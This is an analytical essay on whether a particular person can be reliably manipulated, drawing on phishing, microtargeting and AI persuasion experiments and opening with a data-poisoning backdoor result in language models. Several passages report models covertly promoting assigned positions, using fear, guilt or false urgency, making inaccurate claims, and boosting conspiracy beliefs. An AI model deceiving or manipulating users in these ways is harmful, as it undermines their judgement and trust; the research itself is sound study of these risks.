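# Can a chosen person be reliably manipulated? Targeted effort, people who resist, and the comparison with attacks on AI models

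## The claim and how it can be measured

Targeted manipulation is the attempt to make one chosen person believe or do something by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Confidence tricksters, cult recruiters and intelligence officers practised it long before computers existed, and psychologists, criminologists and security researchers have each studied parts of it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now manipulate people too, and they can also be targets, since attackers have found texts that make them misbehave.

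According to one popular view, anyone who spends enough effort on a particular person can manipulate that person, unless the target is one of the few people who resist almost everything, whereas an attack on a model can be scaled up with little extra effort. The view appeared in nearly that form in October 2025 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where readers were arguing about a new result. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) had just reported that as few as 250 planted documents in the training data could give models of very different sizes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain trigger sets off.

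In the thread below a comment by simonw, the reader londons_explore wrote that a single malicious Wikipedia page can fool thousands or even millions of people, and that models are no more robust. Another reader, lazide, argued that models are more vulnerable because a trigger works on them more predictably, while people lie on a bell curve and it is hard to push them all past a given threshold. Someone then cited classical conditioning, the procedure by which Pavlov taught dogs to salivate at a signal, as evidence that people are about as easy to trigger. lazide conceded that this may hold for individuals if someone spends significantly more effort on each of them, but said there will be outliers who are "essentially impossible" to trigger.

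In the same reply, lazide guessed that a few poisoned documents might get 90% of models to misbehave in a specific way, but that hardly anything gets 90% of humans to do the same thing. If people were handed packets of cash and told to keep them, some would suspect a trap and others a crime. Another reader answered that mass media have enough influence, and lazide replied that you can do a lot with 30%, but that this is a different thing. Nobody had measured these percentages. They are an anonymous commenter's hunches, and they deserve attention mainly because they are specific enough to check.

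One participant, hitarpetar, thought the comparison circular, since we know too little about human minds or language models to liken one to the other. This seems right about mechanisms, but it is a weaker objection to counting how many targets gave in, after how many attempts, and how much the attacker spent. An attacker can record these for people and for models without a theory of either. The counts do have to be of similar things, however. A second participant asked whether poisoning a model is like fooling someone or more like stage hypnosis, where the word "bananas" later makes the volunteer dance. A person who believes a false sentence in Wikipedia has trusted a source that is usually right, whereas a model with a backdoor produces behaviour that has nothing to do with what the user asked. The two success rates would not be comparable, because the attacker wants something easy from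 the person and something strange from the model.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Suppose a stranger phones a pensioner to get her to move her savings. If he tells her truthfully that another bank pays more interest, she can check the claim, and he is using persuasion. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, including by giving reasons the person can inspect and reject. If he pretends to be from her bank's fraud department and says thieves are emptying her account, he is using manipulation, which is influence that bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. If he threatens to hurt her grandson, he is using coercion, which leaves her judgement intact but removes every alternative she could accept.

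Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. Critics of the covertness condition point to open influence such as a blatant guilt trip, which looks manipulative even to a target who can see exactly what is going on. The definition in terms of deceit and weakness covers both hidden and open influence. That suits this subject, because a fraudster who keeps a frightened victim on the phone for an hour applies some of the pressure openly.

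These distinctions affect what a given experiment can prove. Threatening someone with a gun usually works, but its success isn't evidence about manipulation. Cash is an awkward case because an open offer of money gives someone a reason to accept, so lazide's example tests how far people distrust a gift more than how easily they can be tricked. Most of the recent experiments with chatbots measure persuasion. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, complains that people easily conflate persuasion with manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as offering reasons that the listener may reject, and manipulation as skipping that step by deceiving. A chatbot that changes minds by citing facts is therefore only indirect evidence about what a liar could do to the same people, since a liar has more tools but also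 has something to hide.

### An average, a majority, one person

"People can be manipulated" can mean that a message can shift the average of a group, that it can shift most people in the group, or that it can shift a particular person the attacker chose beforehand. The October exchange mixed all three. The Wikipedia page is about a crowd, the 90% is about a majority, and the "outliers" are particular people.

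Most persuasion research answers the first question. Researchers show a message to a randomly chosen group, show none to a control group, and ask everyone to rate their opinion from 0 to 100. The difference between the two groups' mean ratings is the average shift. Simon reports an average shift of about 10 points in a large British experiment with chatbots.

An average shift of 5 points can arise in different ways. Everyone may have moved by 5 points, one person in ten may have moved by 50 while the other nine did not move, or half may have moved 15 points towards the message while the other half, irritated, moved 5 points away from it. Someone trying to influence a named member of the first group would certainly succeed, but only slightly. In the second group, they would have a one in ten chance of a large effect and otherwise no effect. In the third, they would be as likely to move the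 person away from the message as towards it.

The experiment's means cannot distinguish a group in which everyone moves by 5 from one in which a tenth of the people move by 50 and the rest stay put, because no participant both receives the message and goes without it. Asking people before and after helps somewhat, though opinions also drift and people answer carelessly. The spread of the answers provides a little more information, since it stays the same in the first group and widens in the second. But a wider spread still does not show which people would move by 50 next time.

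The threshold that lazide mentioned also matters, because an attacker usually wants an act, such as a vote, a money transfer or the disclosure of a password. A ten-point shift from 45 to 55 may take one person from refusing to agreeing, while someone who shifts from 20 to 30 is still firmly opposed. So even a shift identical for everybody would produce compliance only in people who were already close to the threshold. The useful measure for the second question is therefore the success rate, the share of targets who do or accept what the attacker wanted.

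### Repeated attempts on the same people

A success rate from a single attempt does not settle the third question either, because "enough effort" means trying again. Suppose an approach works on 10% of people each time anyone tries it. If everyone is alike, each person has a 10% chance of falling for each attempt, and a 90% chance of escaping it. The chance of escaping ten independent attempts is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.35, so the share who have fallen at least once is

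1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Now suppose instead that half the people fall 20% of the time and the other half never do. The first attempt again catches 10% of the whole population, and an experimenter who stopped there would see no difference at all. After ten attempts the share is

0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10) ≈ 45%.

| Attempts | Fallen at least once, everyone alike | Fallen at least once, half immune |
|---|---|---|
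| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 50 | 99.5% | just under 50% |

In the first population, repeated attempts eventually succeed on nearly everyone, while in the second they never succeed on more than 50% of people. According to the popular view, real people fall somewhere in between, with a small group immune rather than half.

The two populations also differ in how failed attempts affect the chance that the next one works. If everyone is equally susceptible, someone who has resisted ten attempts still has a 10% chance of falling for the eleventh. If half are immune, ten failures lower the probability that the person is susceptible from 50% to about 10%, and the chance that the next attempt works is just under 2%. All of this assumes that attempts are independent. Real ones may not be, since a clumsy approach can put a target on guard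 and a long series of attempts can wear a target down.

Real data of this kind exist for phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages that lure the recipient into clicking a link or giving up a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tracked 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system whose employer sent them simulated phishing emails about once a month for eight months. In the first month 9.7% clicked the link, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

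If everyone were equally likely to click, a rate of 9.7% per email would lead 56% of people to click at least once in eight attempts, almost exactly the observed figure. That match is a coincidence, so it doesn't show that people are alike or that persistence would work on everyone. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% for one email to 30.8% for a notice about vacation policy, and the later months were generally more successful than the first. Across all the results that Ho and colleagues list, the average rate was about 12.7% per email, with roughly seven and a half emails per person. At that rate, about 64% of identical people would have clicked at least once, and only about 1% would have clicked four or more times. In fact, 3.5% did, and one employee clicked every time, so the clicks were concentrated among some people.

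Eight months is too short to tell how many of the 44% who never clicked would have held out indefinitely. If we ignore differences between the emails, two different workforces would each have about 56% of staff click at least once in eight attempts. In the first, a quarter of the staff are immune, or "essentially impossible" to manipulate, and the rest click about 16% of the time. In the second, nobody is immune, and personal click rates vary smoothly around an average of 12%. After a hundred attempts, the share who had clicked would level off at 75% in the first workforce but reach about 98% in the second.

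Ho and colleagues conclude that attackers with enough time and effort could probably fool a large fraction of an organisation's employees. That seems a fair reading, and it answers the second question. Nobody had written these emails for a particular recipient, and some of the people who never clicked may be people who often leave their email unread.

### What a success costs

"Enough effort" needs a unit, and money is the obvious one. An attacker pays some costs once, such as writing the software or working out the script. This is the shared cost, F. Other costs recur for every further target: an hour of research, a phone call, a stamp. This is the per-target cost, c. If the attacker tries n targets and a share p of them gives in, the total bill is F + nc and the number of successes is np. Dividing one by the other gives

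cost per success = F/(n p) + c/p.

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and one cent per target, and works on 1% of targets. Against a thousand people, it produces ten successes at about $1,001 each. Against a million people, each success costs $2, made up of $1 for its share of the development and $1 for the hundred one-cent attempts it takes on average. Another approach might cost nothing to develop but take $500 of somebody's time per target and work half the time. Each success then costs $1,000 however many people the attacker tries. Spreading the work over more targets reduces only the first term of the formula.

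Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research based an account of cybercrime on this asymmetry. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of users attacked, from targeted attacks, which require effort for each user. Herley told Threatpost, in *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, that with scalable attacks "the rewards are growing linearly and the costs are growing sub-linearly", so the attacker goes after everyone as often as possible. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people and have to make up for it by picking unusually valuable ones. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) adds that criminals who live off ordinary internet users need either costs that scale or an efficient way to find viable targets in a large population.

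*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an example of an attack that can work on one person but is unprofitable at scale. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Low rates of victimisation are therefore poor evidence that people would resist a determined attacker, since most have never faced one who was willing to spend a day on them.

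For a single chosen person, n is 1, so the attacker can't spread the fixed cost F over other targets. If the attacker can keep using the same method on that person, they pay F once and the expected total cost is F + c/p, where c is now the cost of one attempt and p is the chance that it works on this person. The group's success rate is not a substitute for that p. Estimates of the cost per persuaded person have the same limitation. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for campaigning by language model, against $100 for traditional methods, but this is the cost of persuading any voter in the electorate, not a particular one.

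If p is zero, the formula has no finite value, which is what "essentially impossible" would mean in money. The attacker cannot see p and has to infer it from refusals. In the half-immune population above, at $500 per attempt and ignoring F, the cost per expected success is $5,000 on the first attempt. After ten refusals from the same person, it rises to about $26,000 on the eleventh.

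## What tailoring a message to one person adds

An attacker with a single target can try to make each attempt more likely to work, most obviously by tailoring the message to what they know about the recipient. Political campaigners call this microtargeting. In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that advertising matched to people's inferred personality brought more clicks and purchases, a result that Rahman, Cowan and Desai still cite in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026). But clicks on advertisements are rare, so even a large relative gain can leave nearly everyone unmoved. Later experiments, most of which used language models to write the messages, have had results ranging from a clear benefit to none.

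### From data to delivery

Suppose a charity wants a donation from a retired teacher. It needs data about her, such as her age, her church and a few years of social media posts. From these it has to infer a trait or a concern, for instance that she worries about her grandchildren. It then has to choose an appeal that should work on such a person, write it, and send it when she is likely to read it.

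The data may be old, or belong to another woman of the same name. Any inference from them is a statement about people like her, and she may be an exception. If the charity gets the data, the inference and the appeal right 80% of the time each, and the errors are independent, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% of its messages fit their recipients, even before anyone botches the wording or the timing. Whether 51% is good enough depends on what a misfit costs. Let a be the share of messages that fit, g the gain from a fitting message over a generic one, and l the loss from a message that doesn't fit. Tailoring then changes the average result by

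a·g − (1 − a)·l,

which is positive only if a is greater than l/(g + l). When a misfit loses as much as a fit gains, the charity has to be right more than half the time, and at 51% it might as well send everyone the same letter.

In most experiments, the sender doesn't have to find out about the participants, because they fill in a questionnaire about themselves shortly before receiving the message. The questionnaire provides little information, but that information is about as accurate as such data can be.

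Even a correctly measured trait doesn't show which appeal will work. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, write one-line advertisements for an invented phone. Some were aimed at people high in openness to new experience and others at people high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry. Each of 400 participants rated one advertisement, written by the model or by a human, and later took a personality test. On a five-point scale of how likely they were to buy, open people averaged 4.14 after reading the model's openness ad, against 3.69 for everybody else. Worriers averaged 3.77 after the model's neuroticism ad, against 4.15 for everybody else, although that difference could be due to chance. Reminding worriers of their worries may make them cautious. The openness result is also limited evidence for tailoring, because it compares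 two kinds of people reading the same ad. Open people may like any advertisement for a new gadget, and the experiment didn't test this with a generic ad.

More information can also make the wording worse. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 2, a small and dated model, to write replies to toxic comments on the discussion site Reddit. They tried 36 configurations, some of which gave the model ten of the commenter's earlier posts or a summary of twenty. Human raters found the replies more persuasive under a few light combinations of conversation and user history, but several other ways of adding context lowered perceived quality. However, the raters were bystanders, not the people who wrote the comments. Cima and colleagues also report that when Bär and colleagues tried contextualised replies in the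 field, these could backfire and increase toxicity, whereas generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, directly measured the effect of tailoring a message to the wrong group. They sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and showed each participant six short donation appeals for cancer charities, half written by people and half by GPT-4.5. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the participant's own group, and some were tailored to the opposite group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might read a text meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. Participants could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus.

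In the first experiment, with 658 participants, fitting appeals did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, and appeals for the wrong group raised less. In the second, with 642, fitting appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic appeals 11.1% and wrong-group appeals 11.0%. With that gain (g = 2.6) and loss (l = 0.1), tailored appeals would raise more than generic ones even if only 4% of them fitted. If g was really zero in the first experiment, tailoring would not have raised more at any level of accuracy. An ordinary profiling error would presumably lose less money than these wrong-group appeals, which were wrong about nearly everything.

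Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring did better in the second experiment because the human writers were now ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves. But the model's appeals were the same in both experiments, so this can explain at most the part of the change that came from the human-written appeals. The gain was about a quarter of a cent per appeal, small enough that chance is also a plausible explanation.

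### A profile against a good argument

How much tailoring seems to add also depends on the generic message it is compared with, since a strong one may leave very little room for improvement. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported four studies, with 1,788 participants in total, in which messages that ChatGPT had fitted to a psychological profile influenced people more than messages without such a fit. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political microtargeting with a language model in the same year, and Caffier and colleagues count their study among those that found no benefit.

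Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested live debates rather than single messages. They had 900 people debate online for ten minutes, either with each other or with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Before and after the debate, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms.

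When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than against a human without the facts. If we ignore ties, odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage shrank to 22%, and human debaters with the facts did 16% worse than those without, though either difference could easily be due to chance. The facts appeared to help the model but not the humans. Salvi and colleagues drew this conclusion at first, citing a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the facts that was barely significant (P = 0.04).

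That comparison contained a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) gives the right figure as 49% higher odds with the facts, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher (P = 0.07). GPT-4 still beat human debaters significantly with the facts and not without them, but that doesn't show that the facts made the difference. The interval includes both no benefit and more than a doubling of the odds. The arguments themselves do little to settle the question, since measures such as analytical language and pronoun use were very similar whether or not a debater had the facts.

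Measuring an effect this uncertain requires far more participants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues, from a pool of 707, with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average shift across conditions was 9.4 points out of 100.

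The researchers tailored in three ways. They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. They trained models on earlier conversations together with such answers and nine demographic and political facts. They also trained a second model to pick, from a batch of candidate replies, whichever it predicted would work best on that person. Across all methods and experiments, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any experiment added more than 1 point. Other changes added more:

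| Change | Points added to the average shift |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Picking the reply with the best predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring | 0.4 |

Among commercial models, whose makers train them in different ways, size made no reliable difference, and picking replies added only about 0.6 points. Instructing the model to use facts took the least effort of the methods in the table, only a few sentences, and raised the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two instructions based on psychological theory, both meant to fit the argument to the listener, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms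 of the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, which gets people to talk about their experiences.

Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more shift in opinion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. An automated check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 19% of the claims as inaccurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the amount of apparent evidence seems to matter more than whether it is false.

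Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the best settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who started out opposed, and that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

The 0.43 points are the gain Hackenburg and colleagues measured from adding a short profile when the person is already explaining what they think, not the value of all adaptation to a listener. Even without a profile, a model in a conversation can answer the objection someone has just typed. This may well explain some of the advantage of conversation over a fixed text, but a conversation also contains more argument, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

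### Close choices and racing hearts

The strongest recent evidence for tailoring comes from a study of choices between nearly equal options. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The model argued for an order the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tied every reply to their circumstances and values, such as their occupation, income or household, while using the same evidence about the companies. Among these participants, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the rest. When the model's manner of speaking was matched to the participant's personality, 53% changed their ranking, compared with 41% when it was not, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

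Some of the extra changes brought people no closer to the model's order, but on balance tailoring did move them towards it. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each stock. The gap between the model's first and last choices widened in the model's favour by almost the same amount with tailoring (27.6 points) as without (27.4). A small effect might swap two stocks that someone likes about equally but be too small to detect in noisy ratings on a 100-point scale. Researchers who had measured only the ratings would have concluded that tailoring does nothing. The ranking is more relevant to an attacker, but only when the target is already close to switching their choice.

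Tailoring probably works better when the facts about a person bear on the decision. Age and income are relevant to choosing a risky investment, but an opponent learns little from someone's ethnicity about how to argue over school uniforms. Personal facts also matter in health advice, and Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies of printed health materials in which tailored versions were better at changing behaviour. Some of this is ordinary persuasion, because a relevant fact about someone can be a good reason for them to act. The stock advice was less innocent, since the model presented an assigned ranking as its own judgement. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the model as more trustworthy or more often right.

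Data people don't know they are giving might reveal more than a questionnaire. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot in a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all conversations, including those held after the researchers told them, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

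These are large differences from a very small group, and it isn't clear that the bodily signals caused them. The chatbot received either both the measurements and the instruction to adapt, or neither. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68% of its replies compared with 92% for the other version, so participants may have been responding to a more assertive opponent. Giving the model another person's heartbeat with the same instructions would have separated these explanations.

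### The price of a tailored text, and of knowing someone

In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, human writers cost roughly 81 cents per appeal, before any platform fees. The researchers paid 164 people a dollar each, plus ten prizes of $10, for 327 appeals, some of them generic.

Meguellati and colleagues describe the marginal cost of a language model's text as near zero. The estimates here assume a price of $10 per million tokens, the word fragments by which providers usually bill. Appeals in the donation study averaged 36 words. With instructions and a short profile, each might take 300 tokens and cost 0.3 cents. A nine-minute conversation costs more because the model processes the earlier exchange again before each reply. At 20,000 tokens, it would cost 20 cents, and including a 100-token profile before each of seven replies would add less than a cent.

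A target's attention costs more than tailoring does. Rahman and colleagues paid participants $13.30 an hour, so ten minutes of listening cost about $2.22. If an attacker had to pay that much to reach each target, tailoring that cost one cent would lower the cost per success if it raised the success rate from 10% to 10.05%. Tailoring by hand, at 81 cents, would have to raise it to about 13.6%. Someone writing to a million people should therefore tailor the messages even if the benefit is tiny, provided that poorly matched messages do no harm, but someone interested in one person gains almost nothing from such a small improvement.

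Knowing a person well could matter much more, but none of these experiments tested that. The profiles consisted of a few demographic facts, a personality or values questionnaire, a short explanation of an opinion, or at most twenty old posts. Contact lasted minutes, or four short conversations in the headset study. Nobody gave a model what a close friend has: a year of someone's private messages, the name of the brother she no longer speaks to, and several months to learn which approaches she responds to. The 0.43 points from a questionnaire are therefore poor evidence of how much or how little a friend's knowledge would add.

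Learning this much about a person used to take months of work, which made it the largest part of the effort spent on each target. It may now take less effort for whoever runs an AI assistant. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 ChatGPT introduced a feature that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories", so that it can use them when giving advice.

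## How far a conversation with an AI system moves people

The 2025 British experiments with 19 language models did not show why conversations persuaded people more than a fixed text did. Possible reasons include the models' answers to people's own objections, the number of facts they gave, and the length and speed of their replies. Researchers have since tried to separate these explanations and to find out whether a skilled human could be as persuasive.

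### The record before 2026

Conspiracy theories were an early test because belief in them has a reputation for surviving contrary evidence. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss such beliefs with GPT-4. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch 2026, for the research organisation Forethought) reports an average 20% reduction in belief that persisted two months later, far more than earlier attempts had achieved. A reduction of that size would take someone from 80% sure of a theory to 64% sure. The average doesn't show how many people gave up their theory and how many didn't change their belief at all.

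GPT-4 was arguing for the truth in those conversations, which might have explained its success. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues also had a model argue for conspiracy theories. According to the research organisation FAR.AI's page *Gordon Pennycook*, GPT-4o was as effective at increasing conspiracy beliefs as at decreasing them, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent the increases.

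The 2024 experiment had no human persuaders, so it couldn't show whether a person would have done worse. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared models with humans, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individual results spread), which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single text instead of a conversation, and five used some version of GPT-3, which was already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025. The near-zero average is therefore weak evidence about what newer models can do in a dialogue.

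### Debate champions, canvassers and a slower model

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or one of six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

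The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best and were paid to research them, with a £1,000 prize for whoever was most persuasive. The persuaders also included 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers in a persuasion tournament.

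| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | None | 4.7 |
| Canvassers | A week with the issues | 6.9 |
| Best of the tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Debaters | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | The same, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | An instruction to argue with information | about 13 |

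Group averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues made a separate estimate for each human in the first two experiments, counting the coached debaters twice. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the models' average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

The coaching was unusually thorough, letting debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any stage. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but the average shift they produced in the other person rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

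The AI models lost their lead over coached debaters when the researchers limited the length and speed of the models' replies. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With the models held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The models could still answer objections because the conversations had as many turns as before, but the average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

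This makes it unlikely that the models did better because they understood psychology better, although the handicap changed length, speed and the number of facts at once. Other evidence suggests that the facts made the difference. The number of claims predicted the shift better than word count did, and it accounted for 89% of the variation between 13 groups of humans and models. When the AI had to write briefly and slowly, participants rated its arguments and how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower out of 100, but they felt only about 7 points less understood. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

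The total number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate claims did (89% against 75%). Participants were bad at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

The data don't distinguish between several possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may contribute a little, or a long list may look like a strong case to someone who doesn't examine it. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that making more claims raises the chance that the listener will be receptive to one of them. If that is the reason, volume partly replaces research on the target, because an attacker whose model can make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour doesn't need to know beforehand which of them will work. It might also explain why adding a short profile helped so little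 in the 2025 experiments.

### How many opponents came round

The share of opponents who changed sides is the most useful number for anyone interested in a particular person. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. After adjustment, the difference between models and humans was 16.5 percentage points, so the AI won over about one opponent in six whom a human would not have. Slightly more than half of the opponents still did not support the proposal after one conversation with a model, the most persuasive partner in the experiment.

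The 48% includes people who were close to the midpoint and needed only a slight push. It may also include some who crossed it because they answered carelessly or had second thoughts, and the main article gives no comparable share for the control group. The article also doesn't report how many people moved away from the proposal. Apart from the share of converted opponents, it reports results for opinions only as averages.

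Most of the shift didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect doesn't need to last for months if the aim is to get a signature or a bank transfer the same day. But a single conversation is a poor way to change what a person believes in the long run, and nobody has yet tested whether repeating it would add to the effect or only renew it.

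The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with participants who chatted about another subject, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The advertised result that AI was more than three times as effective is the ratio of these two gains, and it is less certain than it sounds because the canvassers' gain could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

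The frontier model raised an average of 14.7 pence more per person than the professional canvassers, mostly through larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the model, which is a fairly small difference. Even if each of these extra donors had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6 of the 14.7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much people gave from a new bonus.

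### Telling a model to manipulate

In these experiments the models argued with information, whether or not it was true. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared that sort of persuasion with deliberate manipulation. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a policy, divided an imaginary investment between two fictitious funds, or chose between two fictitious food supplements. About a third of them read one-sided information cards, and the others discussed the decision with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one side. In half of the conversations it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency, and in the other half it had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

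Akbulut and colleagues published counts as well as averages, so it is possible to calculate how many people switched sides among those who started out against the promoted option:

| Decision | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Even in the best result, about a third of the opponents did not switch to the promoted option. Some of them had moved towards it without crossing the midpoint, others hadn't moved, and others may have moved away, but the counts don't separate these groups. The cards were also an attempt at persuasion, so the table doesn't show how many people would have switched with no message.

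For investments and policies, the instruction to manipulate added about three percentage points, and these differences could be due to chance. For supplements, it added 14 points, a statistically significant difference. But the more honest version of the model did badly on supplements, even compared with the cards, and participants found it repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about health made its conversation dull. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect a weak comparison, just as comparing a tailored message with a bland generic one makes tailoring look more effective.

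An automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies about public policy when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. More than tripling the share of replies with these tactics hardly changed how many people switched. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations don't show that appealing to guilt is counterproductive, since the model may have used it when a participant was already resisting. The judge was also unreliable on difficult examples, where it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

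People who changed their opinion often didn't act on it. After discussing a policy with the model, about 15% of participants agreed to give part of a bonus to a campaign group that shared their final opinion, compared with 12% of those who had read the cards. For the supplements, 10% or 11% would give up money for a trial after talking to the model, compared with 10% after reading the cards. The only clear difference was in the investment task, where participants could gain money as well as lose it. About 61% staked a bonus on their chosen strategy after talking to the model, compared with 52% after reading the cards.

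Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure. Indian participants more often made commitments or gave up money over policies and supplements, but fewer of them strengthened their opinions. This comparison includes people who only read cards, so it may reflect general attitudes to surveys, charities or supplements as much as any susceptibility to AI. Still, a success rate from one country is an unreliable guide to another, and differences between individuals add further uncertainty.

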